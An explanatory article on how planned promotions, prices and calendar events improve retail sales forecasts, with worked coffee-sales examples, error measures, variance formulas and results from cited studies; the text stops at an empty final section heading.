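# Using planned promotions, prices and calendar events in sales forecasting, and what they add to accuracy

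## What a retailer knows before the sales happen

Retail sales forecasting means estimating how many units of each product a shop or chain will sell over the coming days, weeks or months. Retailers use the forecasts to order stock, schedule staff and plan deliveries. The simplest methods project forward the recent level of sales, any trend and the seasonal pattern. But a retailer also has information that past sales do not contain, because it sets its own prices and promotions and knows when holidays and other calendar events will fall. *Retail forecasting* (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2018) describes plans that fix the number, depth and frequency of a category's promotions over perhaps a year, together with displays and advertising. Retailers also need short-term forecasts, for each store, of every product they track separately, known as a stock keeping unit (SKU).

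Suppose a store manager wants a sales forecast for one SKU, a jar of coffee, for each of the next four weeks. The horizon, the number of future periods to forecast, is four weeks. The store sells 90 jars in an ordinary week and 180 in a week with a price cut. Price cuts have come at irregular intervals, about one week in nine. The promotion plan, which is the current schedule of coming discounts, displays and advertisements, has a price cut in week 3.

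Write $y_t$ for the jars sold in week $t$, $T$ for the last week on record, and $z_t$ for the inputs whose future values the manager already has. A history-only forecast, made from past sales alone, estimates

$$E[\,y_{T+h} \mid y_1,\dots,y_T\,],$$

the expected sales $h$ weeks ahead given past sales. A forecast that also uses the plan over a horizon of $H$ weeks estimates

$$E[\,y_{T+h} \mid y_1,\dots,y_T,\; z_1,\dots,z_{T+H}\,].$$

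For the coffee, the forecast from past sales alone is 100 jars in each of the four weeks, because eight weeks at 90 and one at 180 average 100. Using the plan changes the forecast to 90, 90, 180 and 90. The reduction in error depends on how much of the variation in sales the plan accounts for.

### Which inputs reach into the future

Forecasters call an input other than past sales a covariate. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which introduced a neural network now common in retail comparisons, separates static covariates, such as the identity of a store, from inputs that change over time. It then divides the changing inputs by whether anyone can determine their values beforehand. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, write the resulting forecast as

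$$\hat y_{T+h} = f(y_{1:T},\; x_{1:T},\; z_{1:T+H}).$$

Here $x$ stands for past-only covariates, which stop at the date of the forecast, and $z$ for known-future covariates, which continue to the end of the horizon. (Their version produces several quantiles for each week, not one number, and leaves static covariates out.)

The mix of known-future, static and past-only covariates varies between retail data sets. *Chronos-2* (2025) counts eight known-future covariates, five static ones and no past-only ones in the data from M5, a 2020 forecasting competition on Walmart's daily sales. For daily sales at Rossmann, a drugstore chain, it counts five known-future, ten static and one past-only. The past-only covariate is customer footfall, which tracks sales closely but isn't known in advance. Prices can be either known-future or past-only. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable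 Demand Forecasts* (2024) treats a retailer's own relative price as available over the forecast horizon, while *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) treats competitors' prices and flags for whether a product was in stock as past-only.

Whether a variable is known in advance depends as much on how the business runs as on the variable. At the online fashion retailer in *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), the discount on an article is known only for the past, and forecasters set future discounts by hand when they want to see what effect a given discount would have. In *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues write that online shops differ from physical ones partly because online prices have to react to competitors faster than the forecasting cycle runs.

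Retailers know some inputs with more certainty than others, even among those treated as known. Calendar dates are certain, but a retailer still has to estimate how Christmas or payday will affect coffee sales. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017) reports that a distant holiday can alter sales in nearer periods, which is a reason to give a model the whole future calendar and not just the entry for the week it is forecasting.

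Promotion plans are less firm. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, note that retailers plan promotions in blocks of six to twelve weeks and revise their year-ahead plans during the year. A retailer sets its own prices, so it can carry out a planned price without relying on outside events, but it can also change the plan. It may well do so in response to sales, for instance by marking down a slow-selling product, and then the future price depends partly on the sales the forecaster is trying to predict.

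Weather is even less certain in advance. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a data set of fresh-food sales, assumes that promotions, weather and the calendar are all known seven days ahead. For weather, this means using a forecast, which has its own errors, in place of the actual weather.

### Forecasting several weeks at once

There are two basic ways to get from a model to a four-week forecast, and the future inputs enter them at different points.

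In recursive forecasting, one model predicts one week ahead, and the forecaster runs it again and again, feeding each forecast back in as if it were a recorded sale:

$$\hat y_{T+1} = f(y_T, y_{T-1},\dots,\, z_{T+1}), \qquad \hat y_{T+2} = f(\hat y_{T+1}, y_T,\dots,\, z_{T+2}).$$

Giles (2013), in a blog post on regression, works through the same steps: the forecast for the first week needs only recorded sales and that week's inputs, but by the second week the latest sales figure is itself a forecast. Each week's plan enters at its own step. Its influence then travels onward through the forecast sales, sometimes wrongly. Suppose the coffee model is

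$$\hat y_t = 36 + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 90\,p_t,$$

with $p_t$ equal to 1 in a promoted week and 0 otherwise. Starting from an ordinary week of 90, it gives 90, 90, 180 and then 144. The model has carried part of the promotional peak into week 4, when real shoppers are more likely to have a full cupboard. A further term for "promotion last week" would repair this. With a coefficient of −54 it cancels the carry-over exactly, and a more negative value produces a post-promotion dip, the fall in sales after customers have stocked up.

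The fault also appears outside toy equations. Iyer and Dabbeeru built what they call a world model, a neural network that carries a summary of each product forward one period at a time under the plan. When they inserted a promotion and a 20% price cut into a single period, the forecast for the following period also rose on six of the eight data sets where they could measure it.

Direct forecasting trains a separate model for each step:

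$$\hat y_{T+h} = f_h(y_T, y_{T-1},\dots,\, z_{T+1},\dots,z_{T+H}).$$

With a separate model for each week ahead, no forecast is fed back in as an input, and each model can use the plan for its own week or for the whole horizon. Forecasting four steps ahead takes four models, where the recursive approach takes one, as *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) illustrates. A common shortcut is to use one model for every step and give it only sales figures that are at least one full horizon old. Iyer and Dabbeeru do this with LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. Forecasts for the nearest weeks then don't use the most recent sales.

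Past-only covariates are a particular problem for the recursive approach. By the second step, the model needs the previous week's footfall, which has not been recorded yet, so the forecaster must either predict footfall as well or use older values. A direct model can use footfall recorded up to the day the forecast is made.

Neither approach is more accurate in general. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, recursive forecasts are in theory more accurate when a linear model has the right form, and direct forecasts when it does not, but results in practice are mixed. The long-standing textbook view is that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, and direct forecasts the opposite. Green, Day and Abdallah (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that this no longer holds for nonlinear models, because applying such a model repeatedly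 can make it more flexible, which may lower the bias, but can also amplify its estimation errors.

In a year-ahead test on retail data, Iyer and Dabbeeru compared forecasting all 52 weeks at once with forecasting 13 weeks at a time and feeding each block of forecasts back in as if it were actual sales. Forecasting the whole year at once was more accurate on all seven data sets for the world model, but on only four for LightGBM.

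### Measuring the error

Suppose the four weeks pass and the coffee sells as follows.

| Week | Plan | History-only forecast | Forecast with the plan | Jars sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular price | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | Regular price | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | Price cut | 100 | 180 | 160 |
| 4 | Regular price | 100 | 90 | 70 |

WMAPE, the weighted mean absolute percentage error, is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of actual sales. The history-only forecast misses by 0, 10, 60 and 30 jars, a total of 100 against sales of 420, so its WMAPE is 23.8%. The forecast with the plan misses by 10, 0, 20 and 20 jars, which halves the WMAPE to 11.9%.

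The M5 competition used a different measure, the weighted root mean squared scaled error, or WRMSSE. For each series $j$ it takes the mean squared error over the horizon, divides it by the mean squared change from one period to the next in that series' past, and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSSE}_j = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared forecast error}}{\text{mean squared past change}}}, \qquad \text{WRMSSE} = \sum_j w_j\,\text{RMSSE}_j.$$

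The weight $w_j$ is the series' share of revenue. M5 repeated the calculation at twelve levels of aggregation, from one product in one store up to the total for all stores, and averaged the results.

In the coffee's past, sales changed by 90 jars twice in every nine weeks, so the mean squared change is 1,800. The mean squared forecast errors are 1,150 without the plan and 225 with it, which give scaled errors of 0.80 and 0.35. The plan therefore reduces the scaled error by 56%, compared with 50% for WMAPE. Squaring gives more weight to the promoted week, so a percentage improvement on one measure does not apply to the other.

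Both measures score a single number per week. A store deciding how much to stock often needs a quantile instead, such as the level that sales will stay below nine times in ten. Quantile loss scores this kind of forecast. For quantile $q$, the loss is $q$ for every unit by which sales exceed the forecast and $1-q$ for every unit by which they fall below it. If the 0.9 quantile forecast for week 3 was 150 jars and the store sold 160, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the forecast had been 170, the loss would have been 0.1 × 10 = 1. At the 0.5 quantile, the loss is half the absolute error, so doubling the total loss and dividing by total sales gives WMAPE.

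A skill score compares a model's error with that of a simple baseline, usually the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the sales from one season earlier. On fev-bench, a public benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, the score is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios of the model's loss to the baseline's, expressed as a percentage. A score of 40 means that the model's loss is typically 40% below the baseline's. A six-point rise in the score, from 40 to 46, lowers the loss from 60% to 54% of the baseline's, so the loss falls by 10% rather than 6%.

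The choice of measure also affects which forecast looks best. Petropoulos and colleagues explain that the mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, and for slow-selling products the two are far apart. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests on M5, 56% of the daily records for individual products in individual stores showed no sales. The median for a slow-selling product may be zero, so a forecast of zero every day can have a respectable WMAPE but be useless for ordering stock.

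### Separating the plan from the history of plans

Measuring what advance knowledge contributes takes three forecasts, ideally from the same kind of model on the same products:

- (a) a forecast from past sales only;
- (b) a forecast that adds the past values of the covariates;
- (c) a forecast that adds their future values as well.

The improvement from (a) to (b) comes from interpreting past sales more accurately. If the coffee sold 180 jars last week, a history-only model may treat this as rising demand, whereas a model that includes last week's price cut can attribute the jump to it. The fashion retailer's forecasters kept past discounts and stock levels in their model partly to "explain away" certain historical effects. Only the improvement from (b) to (c) measures the value of having the plan in advance. The distinction nearly disappears for purely calendar inputs, such as the day of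 the week, because their future values are always known.

Many studies compare only (a) with (c). Meyer and colleagues tested their pretrained model, which was trained once on many series and then applied to new ones, on fev-bench with and without covariates. On the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, covariates raised the skill score from 36.7 to 43.0, or about 10% less loss. This gain combines the benefits of past and future covariate values. On 12 other tasks, which had past-only covariates, the score rose from 32.9 to 35.6, or about 4% less loss. The difference between the two gains does not isolate the value of advance knowledge, because the tasks are different and few of the 12 concern retail.

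Other studies stop at (b). *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) trained a neural network on sales from Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, and supplied the promotion flag only up to the forecast date, because future schedules may be unavailable in practice. Adding the flag reduced the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.6137 to 0.6102, or about 0.6%. This is weak evidence about promotions in general, and it doesn't measure the value of a promotion plan, because the model was given no future promotions.

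Even with all three forecasts, a large gap between (b) and (c) can reflect a model's poor use of past covariates as well as the value of the plan. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested Chronos-2, a pretrained model from 2025, on random walks, which are series whose next movement can't be predicted from their past. Chronos-2 forecast the series almost perfectly when given a future covariate identical to it. When a past-only covariate ran ahead of the series, and so already contained the coming values, the model did not use them.

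An easier experiment is to train a model with the plan and then blank the plan out at forecast time. When Iyer and Dabbeeru set every plan input to "nothing planned", LightGBM's WRMSSE for single products in single stores rose on all nine data sets, by between 0.006 on M5 and 0.233 on a set of breakfast products. The increase shows how heavily the model relies on the plan. It probably overstates how much the plan improves accuracy, because the model receives false information that there is no promotion, whereas a history-only model's forecasts would reflect the chance of one.

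### The plan as it stood and the plan as it happened

A test can also overstate how much a plan improves accuracy if it uses information that arrived after the forecast was due. In the textbook section *Forecasting with regression*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call a forecast ex ante if it uses only information available in advance, and ex post if it uses later information about the covariates, such as the price the shop ended up charging. Ex post tests can show whether a model has captured the link between price and sales, but not how accurate the forecast would have been when it was needed.

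*Scalable estimation of VARMA models* (2026) forecasts weekly sales in twelve categories at Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, using the realised price for each forecast week. The best one-week-ahead mean squared error was 0.444 with price and 0.752 without it. The paper acknowledges that a planner would have to use the posted price instead. The two kinds of price differ more than their names suggest, because the test calculates "price" as a category's total takings divided by the units sold. If shoppers switch to cheaper brands that week, this average falls even though no shelf price has changed. The input therefore contains some information about the sales being forecast, which no promotion plan could supply.

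Departing from planned promotions or prices can also affect which model is most accurate. A similar effect appeared in electricity forecasting, where *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) added increasing noise to the future conditions given to the models. Chronos-2, after further training on the data, was the most accurate when these inputs were perfect or slightly noisy, but TimesNet, another neural network, overtook it as the noise grew. A retailer that compares models using the prices it actually charged, rather than those it had planned, could likewise choose the wrong one.

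A related problem arises when a model is trained on more reliable covariates than it will receive when forecasting. Past records contain the promotions that ran, while the future inputs contain only planned promotions. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch by keeping the future inputs equally degraded and changing only whether the history is degraded too. The same test in retail would require an archive of promotion plans as they stood on the day of each forecast. Iyer and Dabbeeru observe that no public data set includes a retailer's own revised plans. Gains measured on public retail data are therefore mostly based on the assumption that the shop followed its plan exactly, and they are likely to be too high for any retailer that often reschedules its promotions.

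## How much a known plan can reduce error in theory

Suppose first that the shop carries out its plan exactly, and that the forecaster knows from long experience what each kind of week sells on average. The value of the plan then follows from the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid z)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[y\mid z]).$$

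Here $y$ is next week's sales and $z$ is the plan for that week. Every term is also conditional on past sales, but the formula omits this for brevity. The first term on the right is the noise, which is how much sales vary between weeks with the same plan. The second is how much *expected* sales vary between possible plans. Under squared error, the best forecast without the plan is the overall mean, and its mean squared error is $\operatorname{Var}(y)$. A forecaster who knows the plan uses the mean for that plan, which removes the second term and leaves the noise.

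For a promotion that is either on or off, let $p$ be the share of promoted weeks, $\Delta$ the uplift in units and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\Delta^2}\ \text{ without the plan, and }\ \sigma\ \text{ with it.}$$

A product might sell an average of 100 units in a normal week and 300 in a promoted one, with one week in five promoted and noise with a standard deviation of 30 units. The best forecast from history alone is 140 units every week, and its root mean squared error is $\sqrt{900 + 0.16 \times 40{,}000}$, or about 85. With the plan, the error is 30, which is 65% lower. If the promotion instead adds only 20% to sales and runs one week in fifty, knowing the plan removes about 8 of a total variance of 908, and the error falls from 30.1 to 30, or by less than 0.5%.

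The percentage gain depends only on how often promotions run and how large the uplift is compared with the noise:

| Uplift ÷ noise | Promoted 1 week in 50 | Promoted 1 week in 5 | Promoted every other week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% | 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 22% | 29% |
| 5 | 18% | 55% | 63% |

These figures hold even if promotions don't cause the extra sales. If the shop tends to promote in weeks that would have been busy anyway, the plan still improves the forecast, but $\Delta$ is then a poor guide to how much an extra promotion would change sales.

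The 65% gain in the first example is also sensitive to the noise in promoted weeks and the choice of baseline. Promoted weeks are usually noisier than normal ones. If the noise is 30% of expected sales in both kinds of week, it is 90 units in a promoted week, and the gain drops to 48%. A poor baseline makes the gain look larger. In the original example, repeating last week's sales as the forecast gives an error of 121 instead of 85, so the plan appears to remove 75% of the error.

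The tests in which Iyer and Dabbeeru blanked out the plan at forecast time fit the formula fairly well. Blanking exaggerates what a plan is worth, but it does allow a comparison between categories. These are LightGBM's results for single products in single stores at Dominick's:

| Category | Units sold on a deal | Fall in forecast for planned weeks | Rise in WRMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 14% | 51% | 0.075 |
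| Bottled juice | 31% | 55% | 0.098 |
| Cheese | 35% | 58% | 0.161 |
| Snack crackers | 37% | 44% | 0.116 |
| Frozen entrees | 45% | 72% | 0.162 |
| Soft drinks | 55% | 73% | 0.195 |

Across categories other than snack crackers, the error rises with the share of units sold on a deal. Removing the plan changed the forecast least for snack crackers. On M5, removing the plan lowered the forecast by only 4% on days when something was planned, and the error barely rose.

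### Adding up stores and products

Sales of a slow-moving product in one store are mostly noise. Suppose an item sells an average of one unit a week without a promotion, and a promotion one week in five raises expected sales by 50%, to 1.5 units. If many shoppers each have a small chance of buying, the noise is approximately Poisson, so its variance equals expected sales. The noise variance then averages 1.1 and the plan accounts for a further $0.16 \times 0.5^2 = 0.04$, so knowing the plan reduces the root-mean-square error by about 2%.

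The gain is larger for a forecast of total sales across 100 such stores that all promote the item in the same weeks. If the noise is independent between stores, its variance is 100 times as large, at 110. The uplift is also 100 times as large, at 50 units, but the formula squares it, so the variance that the plan accounts for is 10,000 times as large, at 400. Knowing the plan therefore reduces the error from 22.6 units to 10.5, or by 54%, although the promotion is no more effective in any one store.

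This depends on the stores promoting in the same weeks. If each store chose its weeks independently, the plan would account for a variance of only 4 in the total, and the gain would again be 2%. With a correlation of even 0.1 between any two stores' promotions, the gain would be 15%. Kuh and Welsch (1976) studied a related problem in regressions on totals. In *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, they derived conditions for aggregating data efficiently, partly from measures of how synchronised the individual units are.

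Noise that the stores share does not cancel out when their sales are added up. Suppose the weather moves expected sales in every store up or down by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units per store. That adds 400 to the variance of the total and reduces the gain from 54% to 25%, though it hardly affects the gain for a single store.

Adding up sales across products can remove the gain from a known plan altogether. If a category has five similar products and the shop promotes one each week in rotation, the category's expected sales are the same every week. The plan may greatly help the shop order each product without improving the category forecast. Cannibalisation, when a promoted product takes sales from the others, also reduces the gain at category level. An overall M5 score averages all levels of aggregation, so it combines levels where a plan may help a lot with levels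 where it may help little or not at all.

### When promotions do not run as planned

The product in the earlier example sells 100 units in a week without a promotion and 300 in a week with one. If a quarter of planned promotions never happen, the shop has to plan a promotion in about 27% of weeks to end up promoting one week in five. A forecaster who knows the failure rate expects $0.75 \times 300 + 0.25 \times 100 = 250$ units in a planned week, and the RMSE over all weeks is 54, compared with 85 without the plan. A forecaster who assumes every planned promotion will run forecasts 300, which is 200 too high whenever the promotion fails to run, and the RMSE is 60.

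More generally, let $r$ be the chance that a planned promotion runs, and keep the share of weeks that end up promoted at $p$. On top of the noise, the mean squared error contains

$$p(1-p)\Delta^2 \text{ without the plan},\quad p(1-r)\Delta^2 \text{ allowing for failures},\quad p\,\frac{1-r}{r}\,\Delta^2 \text{ at face value}.$$

Using the plan never makes the forecast worse if the forecast allows for promotions that fail to run. If the forecast assumes that every planned promotion will run, the plan makes it worse once $r$ falls below $1/(2-p)$. In the example, that happens when more than 44% of planned promotions fail to run, whatever the size of the uplift.

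The break-even point is a case of a theorem that Ashley published in 1983 about regressions whose inputs are themselves forecasts. Allen (1984), in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models*, sets it out. If the forecast of an input has a mean squared error larger than the input's own variance, then leaving the input out gives a forecast at least as good as including it. Passing this test does not guarantee that the input will help, and Ashley's own trials left room for doubt whenever the ratio of error to variance was above about 0.7. (With a quarter of promotions failing, the ratio in the example is 0.42.)

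Allen's example was cranberry yields in Massachusetts. Adding the actual February temperature to a model with only a time trend and farming methods reduced the mean squared error from 57.3 to 49.9. Adding a *forecast* of February temperature raised it to 60.5, even though the temperature forecast passed Ashley's test with a ratio of 0.91. Allen advised dropping inputs that nobody can forecast well. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) developed Ashley's criterion into formal statistical tests.

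The best measurements of how often shops fail to carry out their plans are for displays. In *Promotional inventory displays*, Zeng, Agarwal and Stamatopoulos used location sensors to track about 15,000 displays from ten campaigns in about 5,000 stores of a large American chain. Of these, 29% never reached the shop floor, and the rest were there for an average of 62% of the campaign, which makes the average across all displays 44%. Only 2% both went up and came down within three days of the planned dates. Some stores put displays up before the campaign began or left them up after it ended.

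At 44%, assuming that the display schedule was followed would be worse than ignoring it, by Ashley's test, however often the chain ran campaigns. The harm would be small, because a display raised sales of its products by only 7.3%, or about two points more during a campaign week. These rates do not apply to prices, because loading a lower price into the tills is much less trouble than putting up a display, which takes staff time and floor space. Texas McCombs' *IoT Sensors Tattle on Stores That Neglect Promo Displays* reports that busy managers often regarded displays as a nuisance.

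A retailer can partly predict which displays will never reach the floor. In regressions by Zeng and colleagues, large tower displays were 22 percentage points more likely than others to fail in this way, other things being equal. Compliance differed clearly between campaigns but was similar across most stores. A forecaster with such records could use a separate $r$ for each type of campaign.

Without such records, a model trained on promotions that ran is likely to treat the plan as if it will be carried out exactly. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* measured how much this mismatch increases error on artificial data, using an extreme case in which the future covariate was pure noise. When the past covariate was equally uninformative, Chronos-2 in effect ignored both, and its mean absolute error was 0.80, the same as with no covariate. When the past covariate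 was accurate, the error was 1.26. The error of a simple linear model fitted to the same data rose from 0.83 to 1.21, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

An unreliable plan also makes the forecast range too narrow. In the example, noise of 30 units suggests a 95% interval of about 241 to 359 units for a planned week. If a quarter of promotions fail, sales land inside that interval only 71% of the time. *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models* (Feldstein, 1971) gave formulae that include the uncertainty in the inputs, but *Effect of regressor forecast error on the variance of regression forecasts* (2000) reported that common practice still left it out decades later.

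The same thing happens with current models. In a test on Rossmann's sales, Chronos-2's 80% intervals covered 76.5% of outcomes when it forecast sales and customer numbers together. When the researchers gave the model its own median forecast of customer numbers as though those numbers were known, coverage fell to 37.4%. When they instead ran the model on 100 possible paths for customer numbers and combined the results, coverage rose to 73.9%.

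When a shop orders stock, the whole distribution of sales matters more than the corrected mean. The forecast of 250 units minimises squared error, but sales in a planned week will almost always be near 300 or near 100. To have enough stock nine times in ten, the shop needs about 333 units if it allows for failed promotions and 338 if it does not, so the correction barely changes the order in this example.

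### Few past promotions to learn from

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the uplift. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it, and a product may have had only a handful of promotions. If the estimate for a promoted week is the average of $n$ earlier promoted weeks, the error variance is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ instead of $\sigma^2$. With two earlier promoted weeks, the variance is 50% higher than if the uplift were known.

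This extra error can outweigh the benefit of including a weak promotion. For the product with a 20-unit uplift one week in fifty, two years of history contain two promotions, and the standard error of the estimated uplift is about 21 units, larger than the uplift itself. Using the estimate gives an expected RMSE of 36.7 in promoted weeks, compared with 36.0 when promotions are ignored. For a simple regression like this one, an extra input improves the average forecast only if its true effect is larger than the standard error of the estimate. A 200-unit uplift is therefore worth including even after two promotions. *To Include or Not to Include an Explanatory Variable* (2005) makes the general point that an added variable can improve the fit to past data and still reduce forecast accuracy.

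Past examples of a combination of conditions are much rarer than examples of each condition alone. If one week in five has a price cut, one in four a payday and one in fifty a major holiday, and these occur independently, all three coincide about once in 19 years. *FARE* (2026), a retail forecasting method that looks up similar past weeks, therefore searches for each condition separately, because requiring a complete match would discard weeks that are informative about one of them. The usual alternative is to borrow estimates from similar products or other stores. Both approaches assume that effects carry over, either between combinations of conditions or between products or stores.

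More history should help most for products with few promotions, and Iyer and Dabbeeru's results offer some support for this. Training LightGBM on three years of data instead of one reduced its error by 12% for analgesics, the least promoted of the six categories, and by 4% for soft drinks, the most promoted. Longer histories also help a model learn seasonal patterns, so learning promotional uplifts may explain only part of the difference.

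### What the seasonal pattern already contains

The variance formula is conditional on past sales, so a plan adds less when promotions follow a regular pattern. If the shop promotes the product exactly every fifth week, a good history-only method can find the cycle and forecast 300 units in the right weeks. The plan then adds nothing, although the uplift is just as large. If past sales and the calendar predict 80% of the variance in promotion timing, the plan removes only the remaining 20% of the 6,400, and the gain in the first example falls from 65% to 36%.

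Retailers repeat many promotions at the same time each year, such as discounts on chocolate before Christmas, and a seasonal forecast already includes their usual uplift. The plan helps when a promotion differs from last year's, because the discount is deeper or the shop has moved it by a week. Knowing the date of a holiday improves the forecast more if the date changes from year to year, as Easter's does between March and April.

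This may partly explain why separate inputs for events contributed little in Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests. Switching off the inputs for events, paydays and the days on which American shoppers receive food assistance changed the error by at most 0.019. Paydays in the Favorita data always fall on the 15th and the last day of the month, so a model may learn much of their effect from the regular pattern in past sales. Holidays are rare, so the formula gives them little weight in an average over all weeks, even if the forecast for the holiday week improves a lot.

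### Forecasting further ahead

The percentage by which a firm plan reduces forecast error should usually shrink as the horizon grows, even though recent sales become less informative and a plan for week 8 is as informative as one for week 1.

Suppose a product's normal sales drift up and down with a standard deviation of 30 units, and that each week's departure from the average carries over by 80% to the next. Promotions add 50 units one week in five, at unpredictable times, and the forecaster knows when past promotions ran. The variances are then as follows:

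| | 1 week ahead | 8 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Variance removed by recent sales | 576 | 25 |
| Variance removed by the plan | 400 | 400 |
| Variance left over | 324 | 875 |
| RMSE without the plan | 26.9 | 35.7 |
| RMSE with the plan | 18.0 | 29.6 |
| Reduction from the plan | 33% | 17% |

Eight weeks ahead, the plan accounts for 94% of the variance that the forecaster can remove, up from 41% one week ahead. But the unexplained variance is also larger at eight weeks, so removing the same 400 of variance reduces the error by a smaller percentage.

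When promotions last several weeks, the plan adds a little less to a forecast one week ahead than to one further out, because this week's promotions help predict next week's. If promotions last two weeks on average, knowing whether one is running now explains about 14% of the variance in whether one will be running next week, but only 2% for the week after.

Iyer and Dabbeeru ran TimesFM, Google's pretrained forecasting model, with and without the plan, and their results agree with the main prediction. On the six Dominick's categories, the plan reduced error by 10% to 21% over eight weeks and by 6% to 12% over 52 weeks, and the reduction was smaller at the longer horizon in every category. On M5, the plan increased error by 2% over 28 days and by 6% over a year. The short and long tests covered different periods, so the horizon may not be the only cause of the difference. Both tests also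 used the prices that shops later charged, which favours the year-ahead forecasts most because retailers have the most time to revise those plans.

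## Regression experiments on supermarket sales

To order stock for a promotion, a retailer has to turn the planned dates and discounts into a number of units. The usual method is regression, which estimates from past weeks how sales moved with each input. The forecaster then puts the planned values into the fitted equation.

### From a planned discount to a forecast

Regressions for retail sales mostly use the logarithm of sales, because a promotion tends to multiply a product's sales instead of adding a fixed number of units. SCAN\*PRO, an influential model from 1988, relates a brand's sales to price, feature advertising (in a flyer or newspaper) and displays in the aisles, both for the brand itself and for its rivals. Without the rivals, a model of this type for one product is

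$$\ln y_t = a + b\,\ln(P_t/\bar P) + f F_t + d D_t + e_t.$$

Here $P_t$ is the price in week $t$ and $\bar P$ is the regular price. $F_t$ is 1 in a week with an advertisement, $D_t$ is 1 in a week with a display, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is the noise. The coefficient $b$ is the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a one per cent change in price.

Take the coffee again, with sales of 90 jars in an ordinary week, and suppose a regression on its history gives $b=-2.5$, $f=0.3$ and $d=0.4$. For next week the shop plans a 20% discount, an advertisement and a display. The forecast is

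$$90 \times 0.8^{-2.5} \times e^{0.3} \times e^{0.4} = 90 \times 1.75 \times 1.35 \times 1.49 \approx 317 \text{ jars}.$$

The discount alone would give 157 jars. Strictly, 317 is the median, because undoing the logarithm converts the median of log sales into the median of sales. The mean is higher because high sales pull it up. If the noise on the log scale is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean is $e^{0.4^2/2}$ times the median, or about 8% higher, which makes 343 jars.

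The price per unit doesn't fully describe a promotion. Fildes and colleagues point out that "buy one, get one free" and a 50% discount have different effects even though the unit price is the same. A regression with price as its only input gives both the same forecast. Retailers also keep introducing new combinations of offer, advertisement and loyalty reward, so the next promotion may not exactly match any the product has had before.

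To allow for the post-promotion dip, the forecaster can add a term for last week's price, $\ln(P_{t-1}/\bar P)$, to the equation, with a coefficient of, say, 0.5. The coefficient is positive because a low price last week goes with low sales this week. In the week after the 20% discount, the forecast becomes $90 \times 0.8^{0.5}$, or about 80 jars. Modelling cannibalisation requires the prices of rival products. If a rival coffee's price has a coefficient of 0.6 and the shop cuts that price by 25%, the forecast for the first coffee falls to $90 \times 0.75^{0.6}$, or about 76 jars.

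These made-up dips are roughly in line with the research summarised in Ma and Fildes's *A retail store SKU promotions optimization model for category multi-period profit maximization*. On average, 10% to 20% of a promotion's extra sales are purchases that shoppers have brought forward. Studies since 2002 attribute 30% to 45% of the sales response to people switching brands, whereas older studies put the share at 75% or more. Both the uplift and the dip tend to be larger for products that keep well, because shoppers can stockpile them.

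Many experiments use a fuller version called an autoregressive distributed lag (ADL) model, which adds past sales to the current and past values of the other inputs:

$$\ln y_t = a + \alpha \ln y_{t-1} + b_0 \ln(P_t/\bar P) + b_1 \ln(P_{t-1}/\bar P) + \dots + e_t.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, $b_0=-2.5$ and $b_1=1.25$, the effect of a price cut on the following week is $0.3\times(-2.5)+1.25=0.5$, the same dip as before. A week later it is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, which puts sales about 3% below normal. The model can therefore represent a dip that fades over several weeks without a separate coefficient for each week.

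Ma and Fildes tested their autoregressive distributed lag (ADL) model on 915 products from four categories in four stores. They report that it was 30% to 40% more accurate than the same model without lags. Both versions included upcoming promotions, so the gain comes from making better use of past data.

Sales data for one product in one store are so noisy that a regression can give a coefficient the wrong sign, so that a higher price appears to raise sales. Ma and Fildes prevent this by restricting the signs of the coefficients. They note that a wrong sign may do little harm to a forecast but can seriously mislead someone choosing which promotions to run. The same can be true of biased price coefficients.

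### The rule that retailers use

Retailers often use a simpler rule, known as base-lift or base-times-lift. Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien (2019), in *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change*, give this version:

$$\hat y_t = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{in a normal week} \\ M_t + U & \text{in a promoted week.}\end{cases}$$

The baseline $M_t$ comes from exponential smoothing, an average of past sales that gives more weight to recent weeks, and it uses only weeks without a promotion. $U$ is the number of extra units that the product sold in its most recent promotion. (Despite the second name, this version adds the uplift and doesn't multiply by it.)

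If the coffee's last promotion sold 180 jars against a baseline of 90, $U$ is 90. The rule then forecasts 180 jars for either a 10% or a 40% discount, while the regression with an elasticity of −2.5 forecasts 117 and 323. The rule depends on a single past promotion, so any chance variation in that week's sales carries over into the next forecast. Managers may adjust the uplift based on experience.

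Base-lift already uses the promotion plan, so a regression that beats it uses the plan better. That result doesn't show how much worse a forecast would be without the plan.

### Too many possible inputs

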